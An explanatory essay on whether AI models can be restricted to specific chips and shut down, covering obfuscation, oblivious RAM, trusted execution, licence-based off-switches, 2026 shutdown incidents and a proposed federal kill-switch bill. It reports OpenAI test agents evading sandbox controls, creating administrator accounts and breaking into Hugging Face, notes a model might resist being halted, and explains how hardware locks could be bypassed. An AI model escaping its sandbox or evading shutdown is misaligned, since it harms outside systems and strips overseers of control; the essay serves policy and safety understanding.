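# Can AI software be restricted to specific hardware, and what this means for shutting it down

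## Why software can be copied between computers, and why a lock needs hardware

Hardware binding is any technique for making software run only on chosen processors or devices. Game publishers and vendors of engineering programs have used it for decades against unpaid copying. If an AI model could run only on certain chips, whoever controlled those chips could shut the model down, even if its file had been copied elsewhere. Hardware binding also matters for compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. It would give governments that practise compute governance some control over finished models as well as the training of new ones.

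Most of the theory on how far software can be bound to specific hardware dates from the 1980s to the 2000s. Software cannot enforce this by itself, but it can when combined with a chip that stores a secret, as long as the secret is not exposed.

### The parts of an AI system

Running a trained AI model, which engineers call inference, requires weights, code and a processor. The weights are a very long list of numbers learned in training, stored in a file like any other data. The code contains instructions for combining those numbers with an input, mostly by multiplying and adding. The processor carries out the instructions. It is usually an AI accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. Robot control software that uses a trained model needs the same three things. Its inputs are readings from cameras and joints, and its outputs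 are commands to motors.

The weights are numbers, and nothing in them refers to a particular chip. Multiplying them gives the same result on any machine, apart from small differences in rounding. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could do the work of any other computing machine if given a description of it. Ordinary processors can do the same within the limits of their memory, which is why people call them general-purpose computers.

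A program prepared for one chip often won't start on another because the two chips use different codes for their basic operations. Someone can get around this by translating the program or by writing an emulator, which is software that imitates the original chip's operations step by step. Each imitated step may take many real ones, so an emulated program usually runs more slowly and sometimes needs more memory. Faster hardware reduces the slowdown, but it can still make some programs unusable in practice. A chatbot can still work if it answers ten times more slowly, but a walking robot will fall over if its balance corrections arrive ten times too late.

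A developer cannot tie software to a chip just by giving the chip an odd feature that the software depends on, because an emulator can reproduce every feature its programmer knows about. It cannot reproduce a number that the programmer does not know and cannot read out of the chip. All the serious schemes for binding software to hardware rely on such a number, or on some physical quirk of the chip that does the same job.

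### Two different locks

Restricting software to chosen hardware is easily confused with restricting hardware to chosen software. A games console restricts the software it runs, accepting only discs with the maker's signature. But the game itself may not be restricted to the console, in which case an emulator on a home computer can run it once somebody has extracted its data from the disc.

A developer who has tied a model to certain chips can shut the model down by disabling those chips. A government that has made certain chips reject unapproved software can keep a model off those chips, but copies on other chips will keep running.

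*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes both locks for one device. The design, called flexHEG, puts an AI chip and a second "guarantee processor" together in a tamper-proof enclosure. Under "controlled deployment", a model may run only on approved devices. Under a ruleset, the device blocks certain work, such as a training run above a set amount of computation. Together, the two would keep powerful models on devices that enforce the rules. A ruleset alone can't restrict a model that has already been copied to ordinary hardware.

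### Why a program cannot guard itself

Suppose a program starts by reading the processor's serial number and stops if the number is wrong. Anyone who has the file can easily get around this check, either by editing the file to remove it or by running the file unchanged in an emulator that reports the expected serial number.

How a program behaves depends on the program itself, its input and whatever else the machine contains. If a copier can reproduce all of these on another machine, the copy will behave exactly as the original did. So if a copy fails on other machines, it must depend on something the copier could not reproduce.

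Secure encryption relies on hard mathematical problems, but these cannot prevent copying, because a user can copy software without solving them. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) makes this point about programs meant to run only once, which a user can always copy and run again if they are only software. Preventing this requires either secure hardware or interaction, in which another party keeps part of the computation and takes part in every run.

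The argument holds for classical information, which anyone can copy bit for bit. Quantum states cannot be copied perfectly. In *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that some kinds of program can be encoded as a quantum state that no efficient attacker can split into two useful copies. This does not protect weights stored in an ordinary file.

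### Scrambling the program

One could object that the test in the serial-number example was too easy to find. If the developer scrambled the program so thoroughly that nobody could understand it, nobody could remove the test. Programmers call this obfuscation, and for a long time they practiced it without a theory. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues studied its limits in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001.

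Their definition sets three conditions for an obfuscator $O$. The scrambled program $O(P)$ must compute the same function as the original $P$. It may be larger and slower, but only by a polynomial factor. And it must be a "virtual black box": whatever someone can efficiently work out from the text of $O(P)$, they could also work out by feeding inputs to $P$ and reading the outputs, without seeing any code. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm $A$ that reads the scrambled text there must be an efficient algorithm $S$ that can only query $P$, such that

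$$\left|\Pr[A(O(P))=1]-\Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|})=1]\right|\le \varepsilon(|P|),$$

where $|P|$ is the size of the program and $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Both algorithms output a single bit. This is a deliberately weak demand, since the scrambling has to hide only yes-or-no facts. Barak and colleagues proved that no general obfuscator can meet even that.

The counterexample uses two secret strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each of $k$ random bits. Program $C$ outputs $\beta$ when the input is $\alpha$, and a string of zeros for every other input. Program $D$ takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on $\alpha$ for a limited number of steps, and outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

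Someone who can only query the two programs learns almost nothing. To get anything but zeros out of $C$, they would have to guess $\alpha$, and each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$. Writing a program that makes $D$ output 1 would take similar luck. So they cannot tell $C$ apart from a program $Z$ that always outputs zeros. Someone who has the text of both programs, however scrambled, can tell $C$ from $Z$ without understanding any of the code, because they can give the program's text to $D$ as input, which is impossible with query access alone. $D$ outputs 1 when given $C$. It outputs 0 when given $Z$, unless $\beta$ happens to be all zeros, which has probability $2^{-k}$.

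That uses two programs, but the definition concerns one, so Barak and colleagues joined $C$ and $D$ into a single program with an extra input bit that selects which half runs. Anyone who has the scrambled version of this program can set the bit to 0 to get one half and to 1 to get the other, then feed the first half to the second.

When the programs are logic circuits, $D$ accepts inputs of only one fixed length, and the scrambled half may be too long to fit. The paper's solution is a different $D$, which gives out the bits of $\alpha$ in encrypted form, performs single logic operations on encrypted bits, and reveals $\alpha$ if the final result decrypts to $\beta$. The holder can then work through $C$ one gate at a time, without feeding all of it into $D$ at once.

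The theorem rules out a universal scrambler, but not every attempt to scramble a particular program, and Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample somewhat contrived. They also suggested weaker goals, of which the most fruitful has been indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that scrambled versions of two programs look alike when the programs are the same size and behave the same way. *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) recounts how cryptographers eventually found a convincing candidate for it. But *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, then strong forms of black-box obfuscation are impossible for whole families of cryptographic programs.

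Even perfect obfuscation would not by itself bind a model to a chip, though, because someone who could learn nothing about the model's insides could still copy the file to a thousand machines. Obfuscation may prevent people from removing a test of which machine the model is running on, but the test still has to check for something that exists only on that machine.

### A processor with a key inside

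Encryption avoids the weakness of a removable check if the program is unreadable without a key that exists only inside one processor. The design dates from 1979 and 1980 proposals for a physically shielded processor. Goldreich and Ostrovsky developed a theory of it in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, whose first versions appeared in 1987 and 1990.

The processor holds a secret decryption key in protected memory, and the vendor encrypts a program to match that key. In every cycle the processor fetches an encrypted instruction from ordinary memory, decrypts it internally and executes it. The encrypted program is still easy to copy to another processor, but the copy is useless there because that processor has a different key.

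The owner of the machine can still watch the traffic between processor and memory. The contents are encrypted but the addresses are not, and the addresses can reveal a good deal about the data. If a program looks up a name in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, the addresses it reads show roughly where the name is in the list. Goldreich and Ostrovsky therefore asked for an oblivious machine, one whose sequence of memory accesses looks the same for any two inputs with the same running time.

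The crude solution is to read the whole memory at every step, which multiplies the running time by the size of the memory, $N$. Goldreich and Ostrovsky found a much faster one. The data sit in about $\log N$ tables, each twice the size of the one before. To fetch an item, the processor searches each table in turn. After finding the item, it makes dummy lookups in the remaining tables so that an observer cannot tell where the search succeeded. It then writes the item back to the first table, and from time to time it merges the smaller tables into a larger one and reshuffles. As a result, a second request for the same item leads to different places in memory.

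The slowdown was of order $\log^3 N$. They also proved that no scheme of a certain restricted kind could do better than order $\log N$, and Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, removed most of the restrictions in 2018. Two years later Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues, in *OptORAMa*, presented a scheme that matches this bound. For a memory of about a billion words, $\log N$ is 30 and $\log^3 N$ is 27,000. The practical gain is smaller than these figures suggest, because the formulas leave out constant factors, and Asharov and colleagues warn that theirs are huge.

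AI models need less of this machinery than most programs. A plain neural network reads all its weights in the same order whatever the input, so its access pattern reveals the network's layout but not the weights' values or the user's question. The exception is a model that sends each input to only some of its parts, as "mixture of experts" designs do. An observer can see from the addresses which parts were used, and so learn something about the input.

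### How little hardware would do

In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum objected to relying on a whole shielded processor because it performs complicated operations with its key in every cycle. Each operation is an opportunity for a side-channel attack, in which someone infers secrets from power use, timing or other physical traces, and once the key leaks, the protection is gone. They looked for the simplest device that could still enforce a limit on software. Their test case was a program that a user can run on one input of their choice and never again.

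Their device, a one-time memory, stores two keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$, and a flag that nobody can reset. It does no computing. The user supplies one bit. If the flag is 0, the device sets it to 1 and outputs $k_0$ or $k_1$ according to the bit, and the other key can never be retrieved. If the flag is already 1, the device outputs an error. The security assumptions are modest: the flag must resist tampering, and memory that the device never accesses must never leak.

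A vendor can use these one-time memories to lock any program with a 1980s technique called the garbled circuit. The vendor rewrites the program as a circuit of logic gates and gives every wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a small encrypted table. A user who has one key for each incoming wire can open exactly one entry, which holds the right key for the outgoing wire. With one key per input bit, the user can compute the answer for that input and no other. The vendor therefore hands over the garbled circuit openly but stores each pair of input keys in its own one-time memory, so an input of $n$ bits needs $n$ devices.

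This nearly works, but a dishonest user might choose later input bits after studying the keys from earlier ones, and the standard security proof does not cover that case. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed this by hiding a random bit in every device and using all of these bits to scramble the output, so the output stays masked until the user has committed to a complete input.

This approach needs little hardware but very large software. A garbled circuit is as big as the longest computation the program might perform, and it can be used only once. A shielded processor instead runs a small program and does all the computation in protected hardware. Garbling an AI model would be wildly impractical, since each pass through the network would use up a new circuit at least as large as the whole calculation. Even the simple memory device remains theoretical. A blog post with the same title as the paper,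 *One-Time Programs* (2022), says that the required hardware does not exist and describes an attempt to use secure components already in phones and cloud services instead.

The construction is still useful because it shows the minimum needed to limit what someone does with software in their possession. The vendor needs at least some memory that the user cannot read and some state that the user cannot reset to an earlier value. The same method can allow a fixed number of runs instead of one, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this limit works without a trusted clock or a network connection.

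### The hardware in real devices

Actual chips use a handful of mechanisms that descend, more or less directly, from the shielded processor.

A device key is a secret number stored in one chip or derived from the chip's physical peculiarities. The chip can use the key but is built not to reveal it. Often the key is the private half of a pair whose public half anyone may know. Others can encrypt data with the public half, and only this chip can decrypt it. The chip can also sign messages with the private half, and anyone can check the signature with the public half. Petrie and colleagues rely on this for controlled deployment, in which one device encrypts a model with the receiving device's public key so that no other device can read the file.

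Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a chip) signed by an approved party. Code fixed at the factory verifies the signature on the next piece of code before starting it, and that piece verifies the one after. Secure boot alone doesn't stop software from running on other devices, but binding a model to a chip depends on it. If owners could load their own firmware, they could tell the chip to decrypt the model and write the result to a disk.

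A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor can read the data inside, and it encrypts anything it sends to ordinary memory. This is close to what Goldreich and Ostrovsky analysed, although commercial versions generally do not hide the order of memory accesses. In 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that shielded processors seemed too expensive to be practical. Since then, chip makers have built trusted execution environments into mainstream server processors and AI accelerators, usually under the name confidential computing.

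Remote attestation lets a distant party check all this before trusting a machine. The party sends a fresh random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, then uses its device key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old response. If the signature comes from a genuine chip and the fingerprint matches approved software, the party can release the key to an encrypted model, for example. An emulator can imitate every step except the signature.

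The lock depends on the device key staying secret, but a chip's owner can examine the chip under a microscope. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that detects intrusion and wipes the secrets, including the signing key, and that could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also calls for the guarantee processor to withstand attacks that get through the enclosure, and to accept updates only when the required parties authorise them. Controlling updates matters as much as preventing physical attacks, because anyone who can sign new firmware can remove the lock.

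The defender also has to secure every chip that holds the model, possibly thousands of them, because an attacker who defeats just one can extract the weights as an ordinary, unlocked file.

### Stopping by message and stopping by silence

There are two basic ways to halt a running system remotely. One is to send a stop command, which fails if it does not arrive or the system does not act on it. The other is to use an expiring licence, a time-limited permission that a chip or program needs to keep running. The issuer stops the system by not renewing the licence.

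According to Petrie and colleagues, the "only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch into a chip is to refuse to renew its licence, because the owner of a device ultimately controls what information reaches it. An owner who wants to keep the chip running can block a stop command by unplugging the network cable, filtering the traffic or putting the machine in a shielded room. If the chip needs a licence that expires, the same measures also block the renewal, and the chip stops working when the licence runs out. The owner cannot forge a renewal, since the chip accepts only licences with the authority's digital signature. The periodic firmware updates in the flexHEG design would have a similar effect. A device might have to install one every three months or so, and would block the AI chip from operating if it didn't.

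The licence has drawbacks that a stop command does not. It stops the machine only when the current permission expires, so a three-month licence issued yesterday allows nearly three more months of running after a decision to stop. A shorter term reduces the delay but makes honest users depend on uninterrupted renewals, and a fault at the issuing authority could halt machines by accident. The chip also needs a way to track time that its owner cannot tamper with, either a protected clock or a count of operations that, like the one-time memory, can change in only one direction. Stop commands still work where the people running the machine want it to stop, or at least will not interfere.

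A licence restricts only the hardware or software that checks for it. The owner of a protected chip cannot access a check built into the chip, but a check in an ordinary program is a few lines of code that are easy to delete. A model whose weights are available unencrypted will also run on any chip that doesn't check for a licence.

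## Models kept on their developer's servers: the shutdowns and the shutdown bill of 2026

A developer that hands over a model's weights and still wants to control the model needs encryption and chips with secrets inside. Most of the leading AI companies avoid this problem by keeping the weights on servers they own or rent. The model runs on those servers, and customers send requests over the internet and receive only its output.

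Nothing in the model's file keeps it on the developer's servers, and the arrangement lasts only if the company can prevent thieves, careless staff and its own models from taking the weights. As long as the weights stay there, the developer can stop the model by shutting down its own computers, without a special chip or any help from users. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to do this because of a US government order, and OpenAI had to because its models had broken into another company's systems.

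### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, received a letter from the US Commerce Department about the company's two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order required the company to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

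Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the withdrawal that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

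Anthropic also sells Claude through other companies' cloud services, including Amazon's and Google's. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models to all customers. Read literally, that includes customers who use the models through a partner, and keeping their access open would have breached the order, which covered all access by foreign nationals. Rozenshtein also describes a withdrawal for everyone but does not discuss the partner clouds separately, so the conclusion that access through them also stopped rests on the wording of these reports.

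When a model runs on a partner's cloud, the partner owns the computers, so stopping the model takes the partner's cooperation, or at least a contract that lets the developer withdraw the model. This was unlikely to be an obstacle in June, because Amazon's findings had reportedly prompted the order.

The government has not published the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely used its export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public comment period that a new rule normally needs. The department had previously used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips, but never to control access to an AI model.

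Export law is hard to apply to a hosted model because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, who receive only outputs. It would have restricted Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. To restrict users abroad, the government has to treat either dangerous outputs or remote use itself as an export. It is unclear whether remote use counts, so in January the House passed a separate bill to bring it under export law.

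The two sides also disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's version. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with forbidden tasks. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only because Anthropic refused.

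Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the order might be a "misunderstanding". Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before Fable 5 came out, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. Anthropic also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

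Some of the government's behaviour seems inconsistent with its own account. It reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The jailbreak may still have been dangerous, however, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the product whose flaw it was assessing. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein called the facts murky.

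The withdrawal met no technical obstacle. After one letter, Anthropic withdrew two models from users worldwide in an evening, and both came back 19 days later. This depended on Anthropic's compliance, because the Commerce Department did not switch anything off itself. The order was also narrower than a shutdown, because it restricted who could use the models, not whether they ran. Under its terms, Anthropic's American employees could have kept using them.

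### OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic knew exactly what it had to stop, and when. A month later OpenAI did not.

OpenAI (2026) gave its first account in a post on 21 July and published a fuller one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use.

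Some of the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, between 11 and 13 July, parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, also took part. In an outside investigation, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, counted about 700 agents that joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

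The models ran inside OpenAI's own evaluation environment throughout. In an agent of this kind, the model selects the next action, and a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in the cloud, carries out its commands. The agents' commands and programs got past the sandbox and reached other companies' machines. OpenAI does not report that any weights left its systems, and it quarantined the prototype's weights afterwards.

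As long as only one company has a model's weights, it can stop hundreds of agents by halting its own jobs, however many outside systems the agents have reached. If an agent had copied the weights to a rented server, halting OpenAI's jobs would not have stopped that copy.

OpenAI held the weights itself but was still slow to act, and its technical report acknowledges the missed chances. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, and it resumed the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own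 data was affected. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents after another alert on 19 July.

Finding every running version of the model took longer. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests soon after the alert. By 23 July staff had reported that all jobs using the prototype's model family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the prototype and for models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family, which had been in light use. Although OpenAI owned or rented all the machines and had every right to stop them, it needed ten days because it did not know everywhere the model was running.

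Stopping the models did not undo what they had done. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and they rebuilt a whole cluster of computers. A program that an agent leaves on somebody else's server keeps running until someone finds it.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system for halting its research jobs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, says a job's model output stops within 35 seconds of the halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including training runs in which the model acts as an agent. With such a register of jobs in July, OpenAI might have found the last checkpoint sooner.

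Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down, just as software with an expiring licence stops if the licence isn't renewed. A fault in the halt system can therefore interrupt research that had no problems.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene. In July nearly all the delay came before that decision, and a faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when the people responsible saw an alert and chose to let the test run. OpenAI has therefore also changed how it decides to intervene. Automatic monitors now read the models' written reasoning during such tests, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. For the most severe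 alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants such shutdowns to happen without a human decision.

Like any switch on the developer's side, Control Room acts only on the jobs connected to it, so it cannot stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. After the incident, OpenAI also tightened control over who and what can read the weights, which helps prevent such copies as well as protecting a trade secret.

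### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would make such switches compulsory, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would enforce it through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

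The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at US market prices for cloud computing. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that includes one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. A company must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

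Because the first threshold is a price, the amount of computing needed to reach it rises as cloud computing gets cheaper. The second is based on the previous year's revenue, and a model released in June has no revenue from the year before. The bill would therefore not cover a new model such as Fable 5 in its first year, when its developer knows least about it, unless regulators counted the company's revenue from all its large models together. The Secretary could settle how revenue is counted, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

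A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky or as violating the law or the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

The June case shows why the first two items are separate. Anthropic ended its customers' access, but that alone would not have stopped a model that was doing internal work, as OpenAI's was. The fourth item is the vaguest because the bill never defines shutting down or specifies what it involves beyond stopping inference.

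When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider less drastic steps, such as slowing the model's output, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version.

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which have no minimum harm, are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws in a controlled setting) or other structured testing.

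The emergency power begins once the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred. The Secretary may then order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four actions. The company must carry out the order, tell users and operators as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The company must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, so investigators keep the evidence and the company can restart the system later. However, this means a complete copy of a model that the government has just judged dangerous remains in storage.

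Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million. At the higher rate, 25 days of penalties would equal the annual revenue of a company that just meets the revenue threshold. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

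### What the bill would reach

The bill clearly covers a hosted model from one of the largest companies. It might also cover a partner cloud, because the definition depends on who operates the system and sells access to it, and a cloud company could earn $500 million from a model that someone else trained. That would help in a situation like the June case, where custody was divided, because the department could send its order to both companies.

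The bill applies less clearly to the incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not released the model and that the breach began inside a test, so the incident might fall outside the bill, which covers only systems offered to others and exempts testing. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. The bill's definition of red-teaming also requires a controlled environment, and it is hard to argue that the environment is controlled once agents are inside another company's servers. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and a company's lawyers would rely on that phrase. The bill would not cover a prototype that a company uses only internally.

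A larger gap is that the bill does not explicitly require a company to stop a copy on somebody else's computer, or excuse it from doing so. The bill mentions weights in only three places. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available; a company must preserve weights after an order; and a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights counts as a loss of control.

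The duty to be able to "shut down such technology" could therefore cover only the systems that the company runs, or every copy of the technology. A company can meet the narrower duty, but doing so would not stop stolen copies or weights that a developer has released for download. No company could meet the broader duty after a theft, because it has no connection to the thief's machines, and it would face daily penalties for a breach it could not repair. The narrower reading is more sensible, and the wording of the duty to stop inference, which refers to a technology "of such covered entity", supports it a little.

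California's legislature had addressed the same question two years earlier in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as halting the model's training, the model itself where the developer controls it, and any modified versions the developer controls. A developer would not have broken the law by being unable to stop a copy that someone else controlled.

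SB 1047 also went further than the federal bill in some respects. Its shutdown requirement would have applied before training began, whether or not the developer sold the model, so a prototype like OpenAI's would have needed a switch if it was large enough. Developers would have had to protect their models against theft, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down machines rented by customers using enough computing power to train such a model. Some copies could then have been shut down through the hardware they ran on, without any lock in the software, but only on clusters subject to the law.

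### The arguments over the bill

Lieu says the law is needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the switch as a tool that developers of the most powerful systems should have ready in advance. The ten days OpenAI spent looking for running versions of its model are better evidence for this than any hypothetical disaster, because a company that can stop its models in principle may still not have built the means to do it quickly.

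A second reason is that the government has already used the June order to force a shutdown without a law designed for it. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington is going to treat leading models as assets it can switch on and off, Congress must provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

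Others doubt that the proposals so far provide those standards. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names who decides but is much looser about when a shutdown is justified. Read literally, it already counts an agent that cheats on a programming task for a paying customer as a loss-of-control scenario, because the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. With models that do this fairly often, a Secretary who wanted grounds for an order against a disfavoured company could probably find some.

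An order under the bill must be proportionate, the Secretary must report it to Congress, and a court can review it. Anthropic could not count on any of these protections in June. But the order takes effect at once, so a company might lose its customers before it wins in court. The bill also would not replace the export controls that the government used in June. A jailbreak that a tester demonstrates does not clearly fit any of the incidents the bill covers, so an administration with the same worry would probably use export controls again, and the bill would not stop it.

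Another worry is that a switch able to stop a widely used model in seconds would be a target for attack. An outsider might want to cause an outage, and a model trying to finish a task might want to avoid being halted. The second possibility is plausible, since the July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI has designed its system to stop everything if the switch fails, which protects against a model that disables the switch but lets an outsider cause an outage just by making it fail.

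The bill adds less to this danger than its name suggests. The government would send a shutdown order for the company's own staff to carry out, and would have no key or direct access to the servers. Any company running a hosted service already has internal controls that can take it offline. But the bill would push companies to make those controls faster and more centralized, which would make them more valuable to attackers.

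Shutting down a model also hurts people who had nothing to do with the incident. A hospital or power company that relies on a hosted model loses access to it and, unlike the owner of a downloaded file, has no copy of its own to keep using. In June, Anthropic's customers had no more than a few hours' warning, although they could switch to its other models. Under the bill, the Secretary is to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and to consider moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The emergency power itself requires only proportionate action. Whether a dependent service had a working backup during a shutdown would therefore depend on how well the department had written its rules and whether the service's owner had paid for a backup.

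On 30 November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it passed in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. If it doesn't pass, the bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. By then Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber.

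## Encrypted weights that only approved chips can unlock

Some customers want a leading model but will not send their data to its developer's servers. A bank may have to keep its records on machines it controls, and a government may insist that a model run inside the country's borders. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that such customers are asking AI labs to hand over increasingly valuable models. Once the weights leave its data centre, the developer has a contract but no technical way to enforce it.

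Confidential computing, the industry's name for running software in trusted execution environments, is meant to restrict a model to approved chips. The developer gives the customer an encrypted file of weights, and a server releases the key only after verifying that the customer's chip is genuine and running approved software. The customer owns the machine and can switch it off, but should not be able to read the weights or run them elsewhere. If the developer later refuses to release the key, the model eventually stops running on the customer's machine.

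### How the key reaches the chip

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper that Anthropic produced with an AI security company, contains a reference design for this. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar procedure for a provider's model on a customer's machines. With small variations, the steps are:

1. The developer chooses a random key $k$ and encrypts the weights $W$, producing a file $E_k(W)$. The customer can store this file on any disk, because it is useless without $k$.
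2. The customer's machine starts an approved serving program, which loads and runs models, inside a trusted execution environment. The processor computes a fingerprint $m$ of the program.
3. The program asks a key server for $k$, and the server replies with a fresh random number $n$.
4. Inside the protected area, the program creates a temporary pair of keys with public half $p$. The processor then uses its signing key $d$ to produce a signed report, $\mathrm{Sign}_d(n, m, p)$. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
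5. The key server checks the reports against the developer's policy. The signatures must lead back to the chip makers, $n$ must be the number just issued, and $m$ must be on the list of approved programs. NVIDIA's version also rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
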